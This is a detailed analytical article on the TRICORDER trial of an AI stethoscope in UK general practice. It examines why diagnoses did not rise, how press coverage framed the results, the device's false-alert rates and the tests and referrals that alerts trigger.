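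The examined patients may have been less healthy to begin with. In a comment below Lumley's post, Florian Klinglmueller quoted the paper as saying that they were older and had more high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. No other account was found that confirms this, and the comment does not make clear whether the differences existed before matching or remained after it. Differences before matching would be unsurprising, and the method might have removed them, but any that remained would be a more serious problem because all three factors raise the risk of heart disease. The argument about selection does not depend on these differences, because clinicians chose which patients to examine.

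The analysis also left out about half of the examined patients because the investigators could not link them to their records. Clinicians may have entered a patient's details more carefully when they expected to act on the result. If so, the linked half would contain more people with suspected heart disease than the unlinked half. The public accounts do not compare the two halves.

The term "per-protocol" also makes this comparison sound stricter than it is. It usually means an analysis limited to participants who followed the trial's rules, but TRICORDER had no rule about how often to use the device, so a practice that never used its stethoscopes was still following the protocol. The published protocol by Kelshiker and colleagues specifies intention to treat for comparing the groups. It mentions patient-level analyses of links between device use and diagnosis, but does not describe a matched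 comparison.

In the Lancet abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues wrote that use of the stethoscope was "independently associated" with higher detection. This means that the link remained after they allowed for the other factors they had measured, which does not show that the stethoscope caused the extra diagnoses.

### How much low use could hide

A short calculation shows how large an effect in examined patients could have gone unnoticed in the whole group.

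Suppose that, without the device, the examined patients would have accounted for a share *s* of all heart failure diagnoses in the intervention practices. Suppose also that an examination multiplies their rate of diagnosis by *r*, and that everyone else's rate stays the same. The ratio for the whole group is then:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r* = 1 + *s*(*r* − 1)

If *r* is 2.33, as in the matched comparison, the examined patients would have had to account for about a sixth of all expected diagnoses (*s* ≈ 0.17) for diagnoses to rise by the 22% that the investigators planned to detect.

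At most 1.8% of registered patients had an examination, so *s* was at most 0.018 if their risk was average, about 0.036 if it was twice the average, and so on. The table shows how much heart failure diagnoses would have risen across all the intervention practices at these values of *s*, first with *r* at 2.33 and then with *r* at 1.28, the bottom of its confidence interval.

| Risk of examined patients | Share of expected diagnoses (*s*) | Rise if *r* = 2.33 | Rise if *r* = 1.28 |
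|--|--|--|--|
| Average | 0.018 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Twice the average | 0.036 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Four times the average | 0.073 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Nine times the average | 0.163 | 22% | 4.6% |

For patients at average risk, even a device that more than doubled their diagnoses would have raised the total by only 2.4%. The trial could not have distinguished a rise that small from no rise, so in this case low use fully explains the lack of a detectable increase.

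Low use explains the result less well if the examined patients were at higher risk. The confidence interval around the main result has an upper limit of 1.02, a rise of 2%. With *r* at 2.33, staying within that limit requires an *s* of about 0.015 or less, which would mean that the examined patients had slightly below-average risk. That is hard to believe, because their doctors had decided to check their hearts. With *r* at 1.28, *s* can be as high as about 0.07, so the examined patients could have had almost four times the average risk without contradicting the main result.

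Evidence that the examined patients were older and less healthy would therefore cast doubt on the figure of 2.33, because it would make unfair matching more likely and would mean that a real doubling should have shown up more clearly in the total.

Two things make *s* smaller than the table suggests. Some patients probably had more than one examination, so fewer than 1.8% had any. Examinations late in the year also had less time to affect the count of diagnoses. One in month nine could have affected it only in the last three months, and the wait for a heart scan could have pushed the diagnosis past the end of the trial. If these two factors together halved *s*, an *r* of 2.33 would fit within the interval as long as the examined patients had no more than about 1.7 times the average risk. But use fell over the year, so more of the examinations probably took place early, when they had more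 time to affect the count.

The estimate of 15 diagnoses among the matched control patients gives another way to judge *s*. If those patients represent half of everyone examined, the full group would have had about 30 diagnoses without the device, or about 2.3% of the total expected in the intervention practices. An *r* of 2.33 would then have raised the total by about 3%. If the true figure was 60 diagnoses rather than 30, the rise would have been about 6%.

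Both figures are above the interval's upper limit of 1.02, but the true value could still be higher than that limit. A 99% interval, calculated from the published one, would reach about 1.05. The main result therefore does not rule out a large effect in the examined patients, though it is more consistent with a small effect and is also consistent with no effect.

### Whether a doubling is plausible

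The trial counted every type of heart failure, but the algorithm targets only heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, which makes up about half of cases. If the device had no effect on diagnoses of the other types, diagnoses with reduced ejection fraction would have had to rise about 3.7-fold to produce an overall ratio of 2.33. The device might also have increased diagnoses of the other types, since an alert can lead to a scan that finds a different kind of heart failure. Even then, the effect would be very large.

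The EAGLE trial in the United States, which Pillay contrasts with TRICORDER, found a much smaller increase in diagnoses. It randomly assigned 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients to usual care or to an algorithm that looks for a weak left ventricle in ECGs. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that teams with the algorithm diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, a 32% increase (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61).

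Pillay attributes EAGLE's success to integration and reports that almost all of its clinicians used the algorithm. That supports the view that TRICORDER would have done better with higher use, and EAGLE's effect suggests how much better. If the AI stethoscope had the same effect, *r* would be about 1.3, close to the bottom of the interval from the matched comparison. With an *r* of 1.32, the total would have risen by less than 2% even if the examined patients had three times the average risk.

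The comparison is only a guide because the two trials used different devices and patients, and EAGLE did not count every type of heart failure. Still, EAGLE provides randomised evidence about a similar technology that clinicians did use, whereas the figure of 2.33 depends on matching.

### The gap in the raw counts

The calculation also assumes that the main result is right, which it may not be, because the raw counts give a different ratio. The practices with the device had 1,342 new cases and the control practices had 1,984. After adjusting for the number of registered patients, that is a ratio of about 0.82, which is outside the confidence interval around the published 0.94.

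The stethoscope cannot plausibly have caused such a large gap in heart failure diagnoses. The intervention practices recorded 294 fewer cases than the roughly 1,636 expected at the control practices' rate. If the patients examined with the stethoscope were at average risk, only about 30 of them would have been diagnosed. Even if the device had prevented all of those diagnoses, most of the gap would remain. The two groups of practices must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their patients' health or in how readily they diagnosed and coded heart failure.

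Chance differences between individual patients are not enough to explain it either. Treating each patient as separately randomised would give a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.88 around the raw ratio. But patients in the same practice share doctors and coding habits, so a trial that randomises practices has to allow for differences between practices.

In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues planned a statistical model with the practice as a "random effect", which lets each practice have its own underlying rate of diagnosis. The raw ratio adds all the patients together, so a few large control practices with high rates could lower it a lot, but they would have less influence in the model. This could account for some or all of the difference between 0.82 and 0.94, but no public explanation was found. The protocol also specified logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios, while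 the paper reports rate ratios, so the final model may have differed from the planned one.

A difference in length of follow-up is a less likely explanation. The published rates are per patient-year, while the raw ratio uses registered patients. Follow-up alone could account for the change from 0.82 to 0.94 only if control patients were followed about 15% longer, on average, than patients in the intervention practices. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a difference of that size in a twelve-month trial.

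Whatever its cause, the correction matters for the argument about low use because it moved the ratio by about 15%, several times the 2% to 5% rise that the device would have produced in patients at average or twice average risk. A small error in the correction could therefore hide a real benefit of that size or create a false one. The upper limit of 1.02 is much weaker evidence against a rise of 3% or 4% than against the planned 22%.

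Both groups recorded heart failure at three or more times the rate the investigators had planned for, so a shortage of cases does not explain the result.

### How the results reached the public

The matched comparison became public in August 2025, five months before the main result appeared in The Lancet. The European Society of Cardiology's congress listed Bachtiger's talk, *TRICORDER*, as a "cluster randomised controlled trial and implementation study". The listing contains no results, so it is unclear from it whether he also presented the intention-to-treat analysis.

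The table compares some of the main reports and announcements. The first is the BBC's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds*.

| Report or announcement | Higher detection in examined patients | No increase across practices | Fall in use |
|--|--|--|--|
| BBC, August 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Health, September 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Eko Health, September 2025 | Yes | No | No |
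| Medcalf for Imperial, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eko Health, January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Health, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2025, a reader could easily have mistaken the matched comparison for the result of the randomised trial. The BBC wrote that the researchers compared patients from 96 surgeries with patients from the 109 that did not have the device, which sounds like the randomised comparison. It then reported that people with heart failure were 2.33 times more likely to have it detected, but the investigators compared rates of new diagnoses. They did not test everyone for heart failure, so they could not know what share of the people who had it had been diagnosed.

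Eko Health called the study "one of the largest randomized evaluations of AI ever conducted in routine care" but gave only figures from non-randomised comparisons. Fox News at least told readers that the comparison was with "similar patients". Mike Lewis of the NIHR, which helped fund the trial, said in Digital Health that the device could be "a real game-changer".

The January 2026 announcement from Imperial was more complete. Medcalf reported that heart failure diagnoses had not increased significantly and gave the raw counts, but the headline said the stethoscopes "show promise". The article was based on press materials from The Lancet, which used the same headline. Lumley criticised the journal for the headline, but gave both the journal and the researchers credit for putting the randomised analysis first in the paper.

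Medcalf also described the results for examined patients as "subgroup analyses". A subgroup analysis normally compares the same kind of patient in both groups, such as everyone over 65, which preserves much of the benefit of randomisation. Patients whom clinicians chose to examine are not a subgroup in that sense, because nobody can identify exactly which control patients would have been chosen.

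NIHR Imperial BRC also reported no overall increase, but opened its announcement by saying that the stethoscope spots heart conditions "faster and more frequently". Both Imperial announcements described the rise in heart failure diagnoses among examined patients as "nearly twice", although the published ratio is 2.33.

Eko Health's second release made clear that its figures applied to patients who were examined, but again left out the main result. It quoted Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior investigator, as saying that the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes". The trial's population-level comparison, which covered all 205 practices, found no increase in diagnoses.

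## How often the alerts were wrong

About two-thirds of the people the AI stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to news reports from August and September 2025. The reports do not give the number of alerts behind this figure. No equivalent figure was found for atrial fibrillation or valvular heart disease.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The closest thing to a statement from the investigators is a press release from the British Heart Foundation, which helped to fund the trial. Fox News quoted its warning that the false alerts "could lead to unnecessary anxiety and tests for some people". Digital Health used almost the same words, probably from the same release. Galvin attributed the warning to the researchers. The Lancet abstract does not include the false-alert figure. Digital Health repeated the figure after the paper came out, but only by reusing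 its sentence from five months earlier.

The two-thirds figure may cover everyone with an alert or only those who then had a test. Digital Health wrote that two-thirds of the people flagged did not have heart failure "when given a further blood test or heart scan", which suggests that the figure covers only people who were tested. Galvin gave the same figure for flagged patients, but added that doctors found this out by ordering tests. Neither said that every flagged patient had a test.

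The share of false alerts among tested patients could be very different from the share among all patients with an alert. Suppose there were 300 alerts, and GPs tested 150 of those patients and found heart failure in 50. Two-thirds of the tested patients would have had a false alert, but between 50 and 200 of the 300 alerts could be correct, depending on how many untested patients had heart failure. GPs probably test the patients who worry them most, so the share of correct alerts among all 300 would probably be below a third. But if the investigators counted untested patients as not having heart failure, the true share of correct alerts would be higher than the reported one.

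The reports also do not make clear what counted as a correct alert. For example, a flagged patient whose scan showed a stiff heart with a normal ejection fraction has heart failure, but not the kind the algorithm is meant to find.

### What "one in three" measures

If the reports are correct, about 33% of the trial's heart failure alerts were right. This share is called the positive predictive value.

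This does not mean that the device had a false-positive rate of 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition who get an alert, so a rate of 67% would mean that the stethoscope flagged two out of every three people without heart failure. Landymore's headline, which said that the stethoscope fails two-thirds of the time, is easy to misread that way. Most people get no alert, and for most of them that is correct.

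The positive predictive value depends on three things:

- sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the test flags
- specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test clears
- prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the condition

The formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

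The numerator is the number of correct alerts, and the denominator is the number of all alerts, correct and false. The best available figures for sensitivity and specificity come from an American study of the Eko DUO by Guo, Pressman and colleagues (2025), *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope*, which found a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3%.

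The table applies those two figures to 1,000 patients.

| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 213 | 4 | 7% |
| 6.7% | 67 | 52 | 202 | 15 | 20% |
| 12% | 120 | 93 | 191 | 27 | 33% |

The three rows differ in how many patients have the condition, but the algorithm is equally accurate in all of them. The number of false alerts hardly changes, because most patients in every row do not have the condition.

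### Why the researchers advise against routine checks

The table shows why the researchers advised using the stethoscope only for patients with suspected heart problems. About 2% of the UK population has heart failure, according to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI stethoscope rolled out to GP clinics in north west London*. If GPs used the stethoscope on everyone, there would be nearly 14 false alerts for each correct one. In a group of patients where 12% have heart failure, there would be about two.

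Even the 2% row overstates how often alerts would be right in routine checks, because the 2% includes every type of heart failure and only about half of patients have a reduced ejection fraction. At a prevalence of 1%, about 3.5% of alerts would be right, and many of those correct alerts would be for people who already had a diagnosis.

Limiting use to patients with symptoms may help less than the table implies, because these patients tend to be older and the algorithm gives more false alerts in older people. Guo and colleagues found a specificity of 87.0% at ages 31 to 50, but only 70.7% above 70. Reduced ejection fraction was more common in the over-70s than in people aged 51 to 70, yet the share of alerts that were correct was about the same, at 20.2% in the over-70s and 20.9% in the younger group.

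### Whether one in three fits the other results

With the American accuracy figures, a third of alerts would be right only if about 12% of the patients had a reduced ejection fraction. That is high for general practice, and higher than the 7.1% Guo and colleagues found among people doctors had already sent for a heart scan.

The number of diagnoses in the trial also suggests that far fewer than 12% of examined patients had undetected heart failure. The matched comparison covered roughly 6,000 people, about half of those examined, and the width of its confidence interval implies about 35 new heart failure diagnoses among them. If each diagnosis followed an alert, and a third of all alerts were correct, there were only about 105 alerts. At the American specificity, there would have been about 1,300 false alerts among these patients.

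The estimate of 35 is rough, but tripling it would not close the gap. The gap has several possible explanations. The algorithm may have raised far fewer alerts in the trial than in the American study. The one-third figure may cover only the patients whom GPs chose to test. It may also include people who already had a heart failure diagnosis, whose alerts would be correct without adding to the count of new cases. Some patients with a correct alert may still have been waiting for a scan when the year ended. The low number of diagnoses makes it doubtful that a third of *all* alerts led to a new diagnosis.

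### Earlier tests of the heart failure algorithm

When the trial launched, Imperial quoted a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 80%, as O'Hare reported. Those figures came from the 2022 London study by Bachtiger and colleagues, but they were for a different version of the test from the one used in the trial.

The patients in that study were having an echocardiogram at one of seven NHS sites. The 91.9% and 80.2% came from a statistical model that combined two recordings, one from the pulmonary position on the chest and one that patients made by holding the device with their thumbs on its electrodes. The team built the model on 60% of the patients with two good recordings and tested it on the other 346, of whom only 37 had a reduced ejection fraction. The confidence interval for the sensitivity was 78.1% to 98.3%.

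A single recording at the pulmonary position, which is much closer to what GPs did in the trial, had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 69.5%. Of its 352 alerts, 268 were false. So the investigators had evidence before the trial that about three-quarters of alerts could be wrong, even among people doctors had referred for a scan. Bachtiger and colleagues cautioned that the predictive value could differ in a screening population, where fewer people have the condition.

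In the same study, a higher threshold at the pulmonary position raised specificity to 86.5% and lowered sensitivity to 71.7%. That works out at roughly 120 false alerts instead of 268, but 28 missed cases instead of 15.

Guo and colleagues tested a later version of the algorithm, which uses heart sounds as well as the ECG. It averages the outputs of three neural networks, one for the ECG, one for the heart sounds and one for both. The researchers enrolled 2,960 adults at four American health care networks between October 2020 and May 2022. All were having an echocardiogram for medical reasons within a week of the recording, and more than half had come through primary care. The study excluded hospital inpatients but accepted people with known heart failure.

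The positive predictive value was 20.3%, so about four out of five alerts were false. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, was 98.0%. Nine of the 17 authors worked for Eko and held shares in it. They developed the algorithm and took part in the analysis. Bachtiger and colleagues, by contrast, were independent of the developers.

Alerts based on a full hospital ECG are more often right, but many are still false. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* tested software for detecting low ejection fraction on the records of 13,960 Americans who had had an ECG and a heart scan. Just under a third of the software's alerts were right.

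| Test | Patients with a usable result | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that are right |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| London, one position | 979 | 10% | 84.8% | 69.5% | 23.6% |
| London, alert at either of two positions | 864 | 9% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 29.9% |
| London, statistical model of two positions | 346 | 11% | 91.9% | 80.2% | 35.1% |
| United States, ECG and heart sounds | 2,684 | 7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 20.3% |
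| United States, hospital ECG | 13,960 | 8% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 30.5% |

None of these studies tested ordinary GP patients. It is also unclear which version of the heart failure algorithm the trial used. In their abstract, Kelshiker and colleagues refer to both ECG and heart sounds as inputs to the three algorithms, which fits the later version better.

### Who gets a false heart failure alert

Many people who get false alerts have another heart problem. Of the 543 people with a false alert in the American study, 342 (63%) had at least one of the following: atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker, left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical system) or a wide QRS complex (a sign on the ECG that the electrical signal is spreading slowly through the ventricles).

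These conditions change the ECG even when the heart pumps normally. Among people with left bundle branch block, specificity was 28.2%, so the algorithm flagged about 72% of those whose ejection fraction was above 40%. Specificity was 41.1% in people with pacemakers and 50.0% in people with permanent atrial fibrillation. A GP who knows that a patient has one of these conditions should give a heart failure alert less weight. However, heart failure was also more common in these groups, and about 30% to 35% of alerts were right.

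Another 131 false alerts, some of them in the same people, were near misses, with an ejection fraction of 41% to 49%. Bachtiger and colleagues found a similar pattern in London, where the algorithm flagged 43% of people just above the cut-off and 26% of those with a normal ejection fraction. They argued that an ejection fraction just above the cut-off deserves further investigation. Some near misses may also be due to imprecise measurement on the scan. When two specialists independently measured ejection fraction in 194 of the American patients, their agreement was good but not perfect.

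A false alert could also be an early warning. Both groups cite earlier research in which people with a false alert were about four times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later as those with a correct negative. But that research used a full hospital ECG. Bachtiger and colleagues planned to follow up the people who had false alerts in their own study to see whether the same is true of the stethoscope.

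These points make the false alerts less arbitrary than they first appear, but the alerts were still wrong. The 63% figure also needs a comparison. Half of the people with a false alert had a wide QRS complex, compared with about an eighth of those the algorithm rightly cleared.

### False alerts for valve disease

For valve disease, the most relevant study is *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026). It covered 357 Americans aged 50 or over at risk of heart disease, at three primary care sites. A primary care clinician examined each person with an ordinary stethoscope, and a study coordinator examined them with an AI stethoscope. The diagnosis was based on an echocardiogram and on whether the recording had an audible murmur.

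The AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3%, compared with 46.2% for the clinicians, and a specificity of 86.9%, compared with 95.6%.

As Dannii Dougherty told Hinze, only 13 patients had audible valve disease. The AI detected 12 of these cases and the clinicians detected six. With so few cases, the AI's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. Dougherty also pointed out that trained coordinators, rather than GPs, used the device, and that several authors were current or former employees of its maker. The maker was presumably Eko, since the senior author, Rosalie McDonough, was an Eko employee when she worked on the American heart failure study.

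Based on the specificities, the AI gave about 45 false alerts among the other 344 patients, and the clinicians gave about 15. The AI found six more cases than the clinicians but gave about 30 more false alerts, or about five for each extra case. About 21% of the AI's alerts were correct, close to the 20% for heart failure.

Requiring an audible murmur also raises the reported sensitivity, because valve disease can be silent and the study did not count silent cases found on the echocardiogram as misses. McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) explain in *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening* that algorithms trained to recognise murmurs tend to miss disease without one. They cite three murmur detectors that found 89% to 99% of the more serious cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve with a loud murmur, but only 56% to 66% of comparable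 cases of mitral regurgitation, a leaking valve whose murmur is often quieter.

A paper co-written by Bachtiger, Kelshiker and Peters from the TRICORDER team also tested how GPs perform without AI. Fourteen UK GPs listened to recordings from 263 patients, many of them from hospitals. The GPs' majority view for each patient had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 64%, so ordinary listening also produces false alarms. Two GPs who heard the same 26 patients agreed on only 17. The team's own algorithm, which learned from heart scans instead of murmurs and is not the one in the TRICORDER stethoscope, reached a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%.

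### The trial's own accuracy figures

Kelshiker and colleagues made the AI stethoscope's performance a secondary endpoint, but the Lancet abstract gives no sensitivity, specificity or predictive value for any of the three algorithms. In Medcalf's article for Imperial, Bachtiger said "the algorithms performed well" and Kelshiker referred to the device's diagnostic accuracy, though neither gave a number.

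The only figures found come from a reader's comment on Lumley's StatsChat post. The reader, Florian Klinglmueller, wrote that the paper reports sensitivities between 20% and 40% and specificities above 90%. He added that he could not find how the investigators had established who really had each condition. Lumley called this a good point but did not confirm the numbers. Klinglmueller also did not say which figures apply to which of the three algorithms.

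If Klinglmueller is right, the stethoscope missed most cases in the trial, which would be hard to reconcile with the investigators' description. The specificity is plausible because GP patients are younger than people having heart scans and fewer of them have pacemakers or electrical faults in the heart, so the algorithm should make fewer false alerts among them. A sensitivity as low as 20% to 40% is more surprising, but the use of coded medical records could partly explain it.

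Suppose the investigators compared alerts with later heart failure codes. About half of those codes would be for types of heart failure that the algorithm does not target. If it flagged 77.5% of patients with a reduced ejection fraction and none of the others, its measured sensitivity would be about 39%, even though it was working as well as it did in the American study. In practice, it would flag some of the others by accident, which would raise the figure. Similar problems affect the other two algorithms. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a patient may have a normal rhythm during the 15-second recording and still be diagnosed three months later.

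Coded records can also make sensitivity look too high, because GPs have less reason to test patients without an alert. The middle row of the earlier table has 52 correct alerts and 15 missed cases, a true sensitivity of 78%. If doctors tested everyone with an alert but found only three of the 15 missed cases during the year, the records would contain 55 cases, 52 of them flagged, and sensitivity would appear to be 95%.

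Specificity is also hard to judge. A flagged patient who was never tested would have no heart failure code, so the alert would look false even if it was correct.

These errors bias the estimate in different directions, and it is impossible to tell which was largest without knowing how many patients had tests. A reliable answer would require a heart scan for every examined patient, or at least for a random sample of those with no alert.

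The investigators may have done the type of study that could settle the question. On 29 August 2025, a speaker from Imperial presented *Detection of heart failure with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope in primary care (2025)* at the European Society of Cardiology's congress. The subtitle describes it as a "multicentre prospective external validation study". *Quick and easy multi-pathology cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (2025)*, a validation study in hospital care, followed two days later. The congress's public pages give no results for either. The two-thirds figure became public at around the same time, so it might come from the primary care validation study, although the news coverage attributes it to the trial.

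### Missed cases

A missed case can do more harm than a false alert, because a patient with heart failure may leave the GP practice reassured and untreated. The coverage focused on false alerts.

Guo and colleagues' results imply that the algorithm missed 40 of the 178 patients who had a reduced ejection fraction and a usable recording. Another 32 patients with the condition had no usable result. If they are included, the device flagged 138 of the 210 patients with the condition, or 66%. Recordings failed more often in people with the condition (15%) than in those without it (9%), so a failed recording is not a reason to stop investigating.

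The negative predictive value was 98.0%, largely because about 93% of the patients with usable recordings did not have a reduced ejection fraction. A negative result lowered a patient's chance of having one from about one in 15 to one in 50. In a group where 12% have the condition, one in 27 people with a negative result would still have it.

The larger gap is in detecting heart failure with a higher ejection fraction. If 50 of 100 people with heart failure had a reduced ejection fraction, the algorithm would flag about 39 of those 50 at the accuracy found in America. If it flagged the other 50 as often as it flags anyone else without a reduced ejection fraction, about 11 of them would also get an alert, so half of the 100 would get none.

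This matters most for the patients the researchers now advise using the stethoscope on. A breathless patient with swollen ankles has symptoms of both kinds of heart failure, and a GP who suspects it would normally order the blood test anyway. An alert might make the GP act faster. A busy GP could skip the test after a negative result, but should not. Bachtiger and colleagues suggested that the high negative predictive value could help the NHS decide who most needs a scarce heart scan, which would give negative results more influence. No figures were found on how often clinicians in the trial withheld a test after a negative result, or how many of those patients later proved to have heart failure.

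### Whether earlier diagnosis justifies the false alerts

Galvin reported that the researchers answered the criticism by saying the stethoscope also finds real heart problems that doctors might otherwise have overlooked. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2026), the valve study researchers similarly suggested that the value of earlier detection balances the risk of more false positives.

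There is a good argument for tolerating these false alerts, because the next step is usually a blood test, which carries little risk. Many patients and doctors would accept two people having an unnecessary blood test so that a third could start treatment months earlier. Guo and colleagues compared the algorithm's performance with that of mammography and cervical screening, which also send many healthy people for further tests.

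The argument is much weaker at 14 false alerts for each correct one, so it depends on the advice to examine only patients with suspected heart problems. It also depends on the correct alerts identifying people whom GPs would otherwise have missed. Some of these patients would have had the same blood test that week because of their symptoms, so the alert added nothing for them. The validation studies cannot show how many patients this applies to, because they measured whether the algorithm agreed with a scan. The trial's randomised comparison found no increase in diagnoses to offset the false alerts.

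## The tests and referrals that followed an alert

Neither the Lancet abstract nor the investigators' public statements count the blood tests, heart scans or specialist referrals that followed the AI stethoscope's alerts, and no other public source appears to either. NHS guidance does show which tests an alert should lead to, which allows a rough estimate of the workload.

### What the investigators planned to measure

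In the protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues listed several outcomes that would show what happened to patients after an alert:

- the use of diagnostic tests in each group of practices
- prescriptions of the recommended drugs for each of the three conditions
- new implants of defibrillators and of pacemakers that treat heart failure
- the difference in costs between the groups
- healthy days at home, a measure of quality of life based on time spent out of hospital

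The reports due to practices every six months would have added the share of flagged patients whom each practice referred to a specialist.

The Lancet abstract by Kelshiker and colleagues lists four secondary endpoints, none of them about tests, treatment or costs. Medcalf's article for Imperial covers only diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a March 2026 review by Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez, cites the trial's protocol but includes no results from the trial.

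The data should exist, because the research database combines GP and hospital records and includes costs. The investigators would not have needed to ask practices for anything more. They also wrote in the protocol that further papers would report secondary outcomes, so the figures may still be published.

The investigators recognised before the trial that extra testing could cause harm. A difference in test use large enough to affect patient safety would have given the steering committee reason to intervene at the six-month review. The public accounts mention no such difference, but this is only mildly reassuring because some practices had barely started using the device by then.

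Total test use in each group would also be an insensitive measure. Clinicians examined at most 1.8% of registered patients with the device, so even a large increase in testing among them could go unnoticed in the total for 700,000 people. The share of flagged patients who had each test would be much more informative.

### From a heart failure alert to a diagnosis

An alert for heart failure should normally lead to a blood test before anyone orders a scan. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the national guidance that GPs in England follow, recommends measuring NT-proBNP in the blood of people with suspected heart failure. The level determines what happens next.

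| NT-proBNP, nanograms per litre | Next step |
|--|--|
| More than 2,000 | Urgent referral, with specialist assessment and an echocardiogram within two weeks |
| 400 to 2,000 | Referral, with specialist assessment and an echocardiogram within six weeks |
| Less than 400 | Heart failure is less likely, so the GP looks for other causes of the symptoms |

These thresholds date from 2018, and GPs in the trial used the same ones that apply now. NICE last updated the guideline in September 2025, when it reviewed the evidence on treatment and monitoring and left the thresholds unchanged.

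A specialist, usually a consultant cardiologist, makes the final diagnosis. Patients should also have an ECG, and doctors may add a chest X-ray, a breathing test, a urine test and further blood tests to look for other explanations. One alert can therefore lead to more than a blood test and a scan.

Lung, kidney and liver disease can raise NT-proBNP, as can diabetes and severe infection. Some people with false alerts will therefore also have a high blood test result and go on to a scan.

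The test can also mislead in the other direction, because obesity, African or African-Caribbean background, and several common drugs for the heart and blood pressure can lower the level. If a patient taking a beta-blocker has an alert and a level of 350, the GP has two conflicting results, neither conclusive. If the GP is still worried about the symptoms, NICE advises discussing the patient with a heart failure specialist.

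The NT-proBNP level also does not show which type of heart failure a patient might have. The algorithm targets the type with reduced ejection fraction, which only the scan can distinguish from the others.

### Atrial fibrillation and murmurs

Atrial fibrillation is the easiest of the three conditions to check. The AI stethoscope has already recorded a single-lead ECG, so the clinician can look at the trace, then confirm the rhythm with a standard twelve-lead ECG. If the rhythm comes and goes, the patient may need to wear a recorder for a day or longer. A false alert usually leads to just one short, painless test. If atrial fibrillation is confirmed, the next decision is whether to prescribe drugs that prevent clots, which lower the risk of stroke but increase the risk of bleeding.

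A rise in these ECGs would be hard to detect from national waiting times. A health minister said in an April 2026 answer that the official dataset on diagnostic waits does not cover ECGs (*Heart Valve Disease*, Parallel Parliament).

The same answer described the echocardiogram as the primary test for suspected valve disease. No routine blood test comes before the scan, which makes false murmur alerts more of a burden than they first appear. The GP can listen again with the same stethoscope and decide that there is no murmur, but failing to hear one is little reason to dismiss the alert, because the device is meant to catch murmurs that doctors miss.

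In the American valve study, the AI flagged about 57 of 357 patients, 12 of them correctly. If every alert led to a scan, that would be about 160 scans per 1,000 patients examined. Clinicians with ordinary stethoscopes would have sent about 60 per 1,000 for scans. The patients were aged 50 or over and at risk of heart disease, so the scan rate should be lower in GP patients of all ages.

The specialist services that receive these patients are also short of capacity. HSJ Information's *Getting to the heart of care for patients with structural heart disease* (2026) describes problems at every stage of care in England, from detection and scanning to clinic review and treatment, and identifies lack of capacity as the underlying cause. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes replacement heart valves, funded the work through an educational grant, but HSJ Information kept editorial control.

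### The guideline written for the trial

Clinicians in the trial had a local guideline for acting on alerts, which hospital and primary care leaders in North West London and North Wales had agreed. Kelshiker and colleagues called it the first regional NHS guideline for an AI tool aimed at primary care. It followed NICE's national guidance, but clinicians made the final decision.

NICE's heart failure recommendations apply to people whose doctor already suspects the disease. A guideline for the stethoscope also had to cover patients with an alert but no symptoms. Practices could join the trial only if they could order the blood test, which suggests that it remained the first step for heart failure.

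There is no public figure for how often clinicians followed the guideline. Kelshiker and colleagues expected "variable adherence" and warned that it could limit the device's effect. They planned to compare adherence with clinicians' questionnaire answers and with the main results, but the public accounts do not include that analysis.

Some clinicians clearly did act on alerts, since Euronews reported that blood tests or scans revealed the false ones.

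The missing figure for how often clinicians acted on alerts matters for the main result as well as the burden. Most explanations for the unchanged number of diagnoses concern how seldom clinicians used the stethoscope. If they also ignored many of its alerts, the device could not have led to diagnoses in those patients, however accurate it was. Low adherence would mean fewer unnecessary tests but also fewer diagnoses, so a small burden would not necessarily be a good result.

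### An illustration with 300 alerts

This illustration uses assumed numbers and is not a trial result. It starts with 300 heart failure alerts, of which 100 are correct, in line with the reported one in three.

The assumptions are:

1. Every patient with an alert has an NT-proBNP test.
2. Of the patients who have heart failure, 95% have a level of at least 400.
3. Of the patients with a false alert, 40% also have a level of at least 400, for some other reason.
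4. Every patient with a level of at least 400 has one echocardiogram and one specialist assessment.

The last column shows the same 100 correct alerts, but with 14 false alerts for each one. This is roughly the ratio expected from the American accuracy figures if GPs examined everybody.

| | One in three alerts right | One in 15 alerts right |
|--|--|--|
| Correct alerts | 100 | 100 |
| False alerts | 200 | 1,400 |
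| Blood tests | 300 | 1,500 |
| False alerts that the blood test clears | 120 | 840 |
| Echocardiograms | 175 | 655 |
| Specialist assessments | 175 | 655 |
| Confirmed diagnoses | 95 | 95 |
| Echocardiograms per diagnosis | 1.8 | 6.9 |

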